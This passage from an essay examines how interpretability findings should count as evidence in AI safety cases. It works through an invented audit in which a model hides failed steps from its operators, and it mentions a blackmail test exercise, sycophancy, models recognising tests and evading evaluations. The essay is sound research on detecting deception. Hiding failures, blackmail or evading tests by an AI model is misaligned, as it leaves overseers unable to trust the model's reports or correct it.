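Events since then mostly fit his view. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training in 2026 after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. Developers have also designed tests with an audience in mind. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that an exercise in which a model resorted to blackmail was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people".

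Francesca Gomez replied to Greenblatt with an example from medicine. Doctors sometimes treat a patient before any outward sign of illness appears because an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, shows a pattern that has proved to be an early warning. If researchers established a similar link between an internal signal and observable misbehaviour, people might later act on the signal alone. Gomez is only mildly optimistic that researchers will find such a link, and she concedes that a decision-maker who would rather not find a problem could easily dismiss the signal.

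Greenblatt accepts that internal evidence could be enough if, for instance, a model's decoded reasoning looked malign and also predicted what the model did. It is harder to establish whether a link between internal evidence and behavior found in one model would hold in the next. Doctors have EEGs and known outcomes for a great many patients, while AI auditors have a few dozen models with planted faults.

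Behavioural evidence may also become harder to get. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team worries about this because models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Greenblatt accepts that if harmful actions become too subtle for people to understand even with help, a misaligned model could take them without leaving any persuasive evidence.

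### A brain scan before release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped for much more in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. He wanted a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other faults. A developer would scan the model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor uses an MRI to diagnose a disease and then to check the treatment. He expected formal tests like this to become a key part of how developers check their most capable models.

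Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei bet strongly that it would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. He opposed mandating scans by law at that stage, because nobody could yet say what the law should require. He preferred a rule making developers disclose how they use interpretability before release.

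A clean scan of this kind could carry real weight in a safety case. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that anything like current methods will produce one. He once thought interpretability might be the only route to highly reliable safeguards, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. He argued that interpretability might show that a model is misaligned, but that failing to find misalignment is weak evidence that the model is aligned, because researchers can't know what they have missed or whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. Amodei's own figures illustrate the problem. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small one might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at 3% or less.

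Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. Even a weak method helps if it makes different mistakes from the others. Developers can use a probe that needs little compute to select transcripts for closer review, and a strange reading can suggest an explanation to test by other means. But they can't assume that the methods make different mistakes. They should check by taking the planted faults that behavioural tests miss and measuring how many the interpretability method catches.

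Amodei and Nanda's disagreement is largely about how sensitive these methods can become, which nobody knows. Both companies' research has since moved closer to Nanda's position. His team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress. According to the summary of Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), one of his examples is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to understand models fully to doing work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

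Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company set a more modest goal than the brain scan. It wanted interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" to its alignment assessments, and had moderate confidence of achieving this. In October it retired the wider goal that contained this aim, noting that all its recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) included interpretability evidence. Including the evidence doesn't show that it added anything to the behavioural tests. Amodei's longer bet is still open because it runs until 2035, ten years after his essay.

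### Judging each claim, and showing the evidence

Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argued that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks it wiser to go "claim by claim". He was writing about research programmes, but the rule also suits safety cases. A reviewer needs to know whether a particular feature supports a particular claim about a particular model, and she can judge that without an opinion on whether sparse autoencoders work in general.

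Potts works on interpretability but would put behavioural evidence first. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large, varied teams of people and AIs trying to expose its weaknesses, and would use activations to strengthen those tests. He cites the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits or activations helped to find or fix it.

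Unlike flattery, though, a hidden goal may not be easy to see in ordinary conversation. Potts expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial, so he wants long-term investment in interpretability. Some models already recognise a simulation and say so, which suggests that the tests have begun to fail.

A reviewer has to see the evidence behind a claim to judge it. Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much of that evidence as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Rival companies could then see each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them, scientists who don't profit from fast development could help set standards, and readers could tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one. For an internal finding, this would mean publishing the example texts, the number of features searched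 and the candidates the auditor rejected.

Cotra doesn't expect complete openness, because companies want to protect trade secrets and evaluators have limited time. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. A developer might also fear that future models will learn from published details how to evade its tests. Private access for outsiders avoids some of these problems. According to Anthropic's current roadmap (2026), the company has committed to embedding independent evaluators, with deeper access than outsiders usually get. But unless the evaluators publish their evidence, everyone else has to trust their judgement.

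### Four roles for a finding

These disagreements matter less once a reviewer asks what part a finding plays in the argument. The same feature for concealment could have any of four roles:

| Role | What someone would use the finding to argue |
|---|---|
| Lead | We should test whether the model hides its failures. |
| Defeater | The claim that the model never hides failures is now in doubt. |
| Corroboration | Behavioural tests suggest that the model hides failures, and its internals agree. |
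| Load-bearing support | The model hides nothing, because this feature is never active. |

A lead needs almost no support. The auditor should record how she found it, but it doesn't matter much if her method is unreliable, because someone will check the lead by other means. Everyone discussed above could accept this use. The danger comes in the follow-up. Greenblatt warns that with enough optimisation, a researcher might make any model look misaligned. Whoever follows the lead should therefore say how many prompts they tried and whether they adjusted them until the model misbehaved.

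A defeater has to count against a particular claim, in the spirit of Potts's rule. To do so, it needs at least a tested label and a comparison with random features. An internal finding alone probably won't get a model withdrawn, by Greenblatt's argument, but a reviewer can still insist that the developer answer it. Cotra's argument implies that the developer should publish the answer with the evidence.

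Corroborating evidence should carry more weight the more independent it is of the evidence it supports. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their cases by using other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. The prompt experiments are the more independent check because they don't rely on reading activations. Using the descriptions this way is close to what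 Greenblatt has in mind when he says internal evidence could give minor or moderate support to one interpretation of a model's behaviour.

A safety claim should rest on a method's findings only if the method's detection rate has been measured on faults like those the model might have. Amodei's scan would qualify if it worked as he hoped. Nanda, Potts and Greenblatt would not rest a safety claim on current methods. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests giving each source of evidence a ceiling, the highest confidence it could justify. A safety case would be unsound if it claimed more confidence than its combined ceilings allowed. But nobody has worked out such a ceiling for interpretability findings, or how to combine ceilings for different kinds of evidence.

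Sorting findings by role is easier than giving them numerical weights. Two of the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case tried to weigh its evidence formally. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they say the exercise was valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, although its outputs were not directly useful.

### Whether alarming findings need less support

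A reviewer might demand less of a finding that counts against a model than of one that counts in its favour. The case for this rests on what happens next. A precaution is worth taking when

probability of a hidden goal > cost of the precaution / loss it would prevent

Suppose that releasing a model with a hidden goal would cause a loss of 50 units. On the same scale, a two-week investigation is a loss of 1, cancelling the release is a loss of 20, and running a monitor is a loss of 0.05. Suppose also that any one of these three measures would prevent the whole loss of 50, and that the reviewer starts with a 1% risk that the model has a hidden goal.

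| Decision | Worth it if the risk is | What the evidence must do to the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate for two weeks | Above 2% | Double them |
| Cancel the release | Above 40% | Multiply them by 66 |
| Switch off the monitor | Below 0.1% | Divide them by 10 |

Fairly weak evidence of a problem justifies an investigation because investigating takes few resources. An audit with a 10% false-alarm rate would have to catch about 91% of hidden goals to justify switching off the monitor. Cancelling the release because of an alarming finding requires stronger evidence than either of these.

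The reviewer should also use the same error rates whether the evidence counts for or against safety. Nanda complains that people who distrust behavioural tests often fail to hold interpretability to the same standard. A developer can make a similar mistake by dismissing an active "deception" feature as unreliable and then citing an inactive one as reassurance.

A low bar produces false alarms. If a developer watches 20 independent warning features, and each has a 5% chance of being active in a sound model, at least one will be active in 64% of sound models. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms may ignore the next alarm even if it is real. The developer therefore needs a false-alarm rate for the whole set of features and a quick first check before a full investigation.

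A low bar also gives developers a reason to audit less. The earlier audit, which catches 70% of hidden goals, would lead to a two-week delay about one time in nine, nearly always over a sound model. A developer could avoid these delays by never running the audit.

Even a developer acting in good faith can find reasons to stop running a check. Anthropic checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow. The check found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. That sensibly saves effort if the check works, but the published explanation mentions no test with planted conflicts, which would have shown whether it does. Anthropic later ran the check on another sample, and again it flagged nothing.

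Reviewers can reduce this incentive by giving a safety case no credit for the absence of faults that nobody searched for. They should do this because the developer already bears the burden of proof. The developer and reviewer could also agree on the size of the search beforehand and publish the result whether or not it finds faults.

### An invented case: twelve transcripts

In this invented example, a developer wants to release a model that runs computing jobs and reports on them. In its safety case, the developer claims that the model doesn't knowingly hide failed steps from its operators. In 2,000 test transcripts, the model left a failed step out of its report 100 times, which the developer attributes to brevity. An auditor then searches 400 features and finds one that activates most strongly on texts about people hiding things. She labels it "concealment". It is active in twelve of the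 transcripts.

So far she has a lead. A search of 400 features could easily turn up such a match by accident, but reading twelve transcripts takes only an hour.

**Label checks.** In three of the twelve transcripts, the model rightly refused to reveal another customer's data, and texts about medical confidentiality also activate the feature, so she changes the label to "withholding information". She gives a second reader the new label and 200 fresh texts from two sources, including some that activate the feature only weakly. The reader correctly identifies 84 of the 100 active texts and 93 of the 100 inactive ones. In each of the other nine transcripts, the model left out a failed step, but this could be a coincidence, so the finding is still only a lead.

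**Random baseline.** The model left out a failed step in 5% of all the transcripts, so an unrelated feature active in twelve transcripts would be active in fewer than one with an omission, on average. The auditor checks 300 random features that are each active in about twelve transcripts. Most are active in none or one of the transcripts with an omission, and the highest count is four, compared with nine for her feature. The finding is now a defeater, and the developer has to explain why the omissions coincide with a feature for withholding information, though the feature might respond to any omission, including innocent ones.

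**Intervention.** *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on whether a model's statements about itself can count as evidence, proposes a rule that also applies here. Researchers should identify the internal state independently of the reports they want to explain, then change it while keeping the prompt fixed. The auditor chose her feature from ordinary texts before reading any reports. She runs the nine prompts 20 times each. The model leaves out the failure in 108 of the 180 runs, but in only 45 when she removes the feature. When she instead removes random features one at a time, it leaves out the failure in 88 to 127 runs.

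The feature therefore contributes to the omissions, but a feature for brevity might do the same. She adds a sentence to the prompts saying that the operator will read the full log. This gives a model that hides failures a reason to mention them, but it gives no such reason to a model that is merely brief. The omissions fall to 40, compared with 105 when the sentence says that nobody will read the log. This result is strong evidence against the developer's claim, and anyone can understand it without trusting the autoencoder. The internal finding can now be used as corroboration.

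**Random sampling.** The auditor randomly draws 1,000 jobs with a failed step from those the model is likely to be given in use. A reader who can't see the activations finds 50 reports that leave out the failure. The feature is active in 20 of those, and in 10 of the other 950. The finding still corroborates the behavioural result, but only for some of the omissions. The other 30 may be honest oversights, or the model may have hidden those failures through another mechanism, and a monitor based on the feature would miss them all.

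**Planted faults.** The developer retrains the model, and the feature is never active in another 1,000 jobs. The developer wants to cite this as proof that the model no longer hides anything, but the earlier results can't support a claim of absence. The developer trains 20 models to hide failures in various ways and mixes them with 20 sound ones. Auditors who don't know which are which follow the same procedure and flag 11 of the faulty models and 2 of the sound ones.

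At those rates, a clean result only halves the odds that the model still hides failures. A reviewer who put the risk at 10% would lower it to about 5%. The inactive feature can corroborate other evidence that the retraining worked, but it can't support that claim on its own. If the reviewer required a detection rate of at least 91%, the same as for switching off the monitor, auditors would have to catch 32 planted faults out of 32 to show it with 95% confidence. Even then, the result would apply only to faults like the planted ones. The feature's inactivity would be even weaker evidence if the developer had used the feature to choose between retrained versions of the model.
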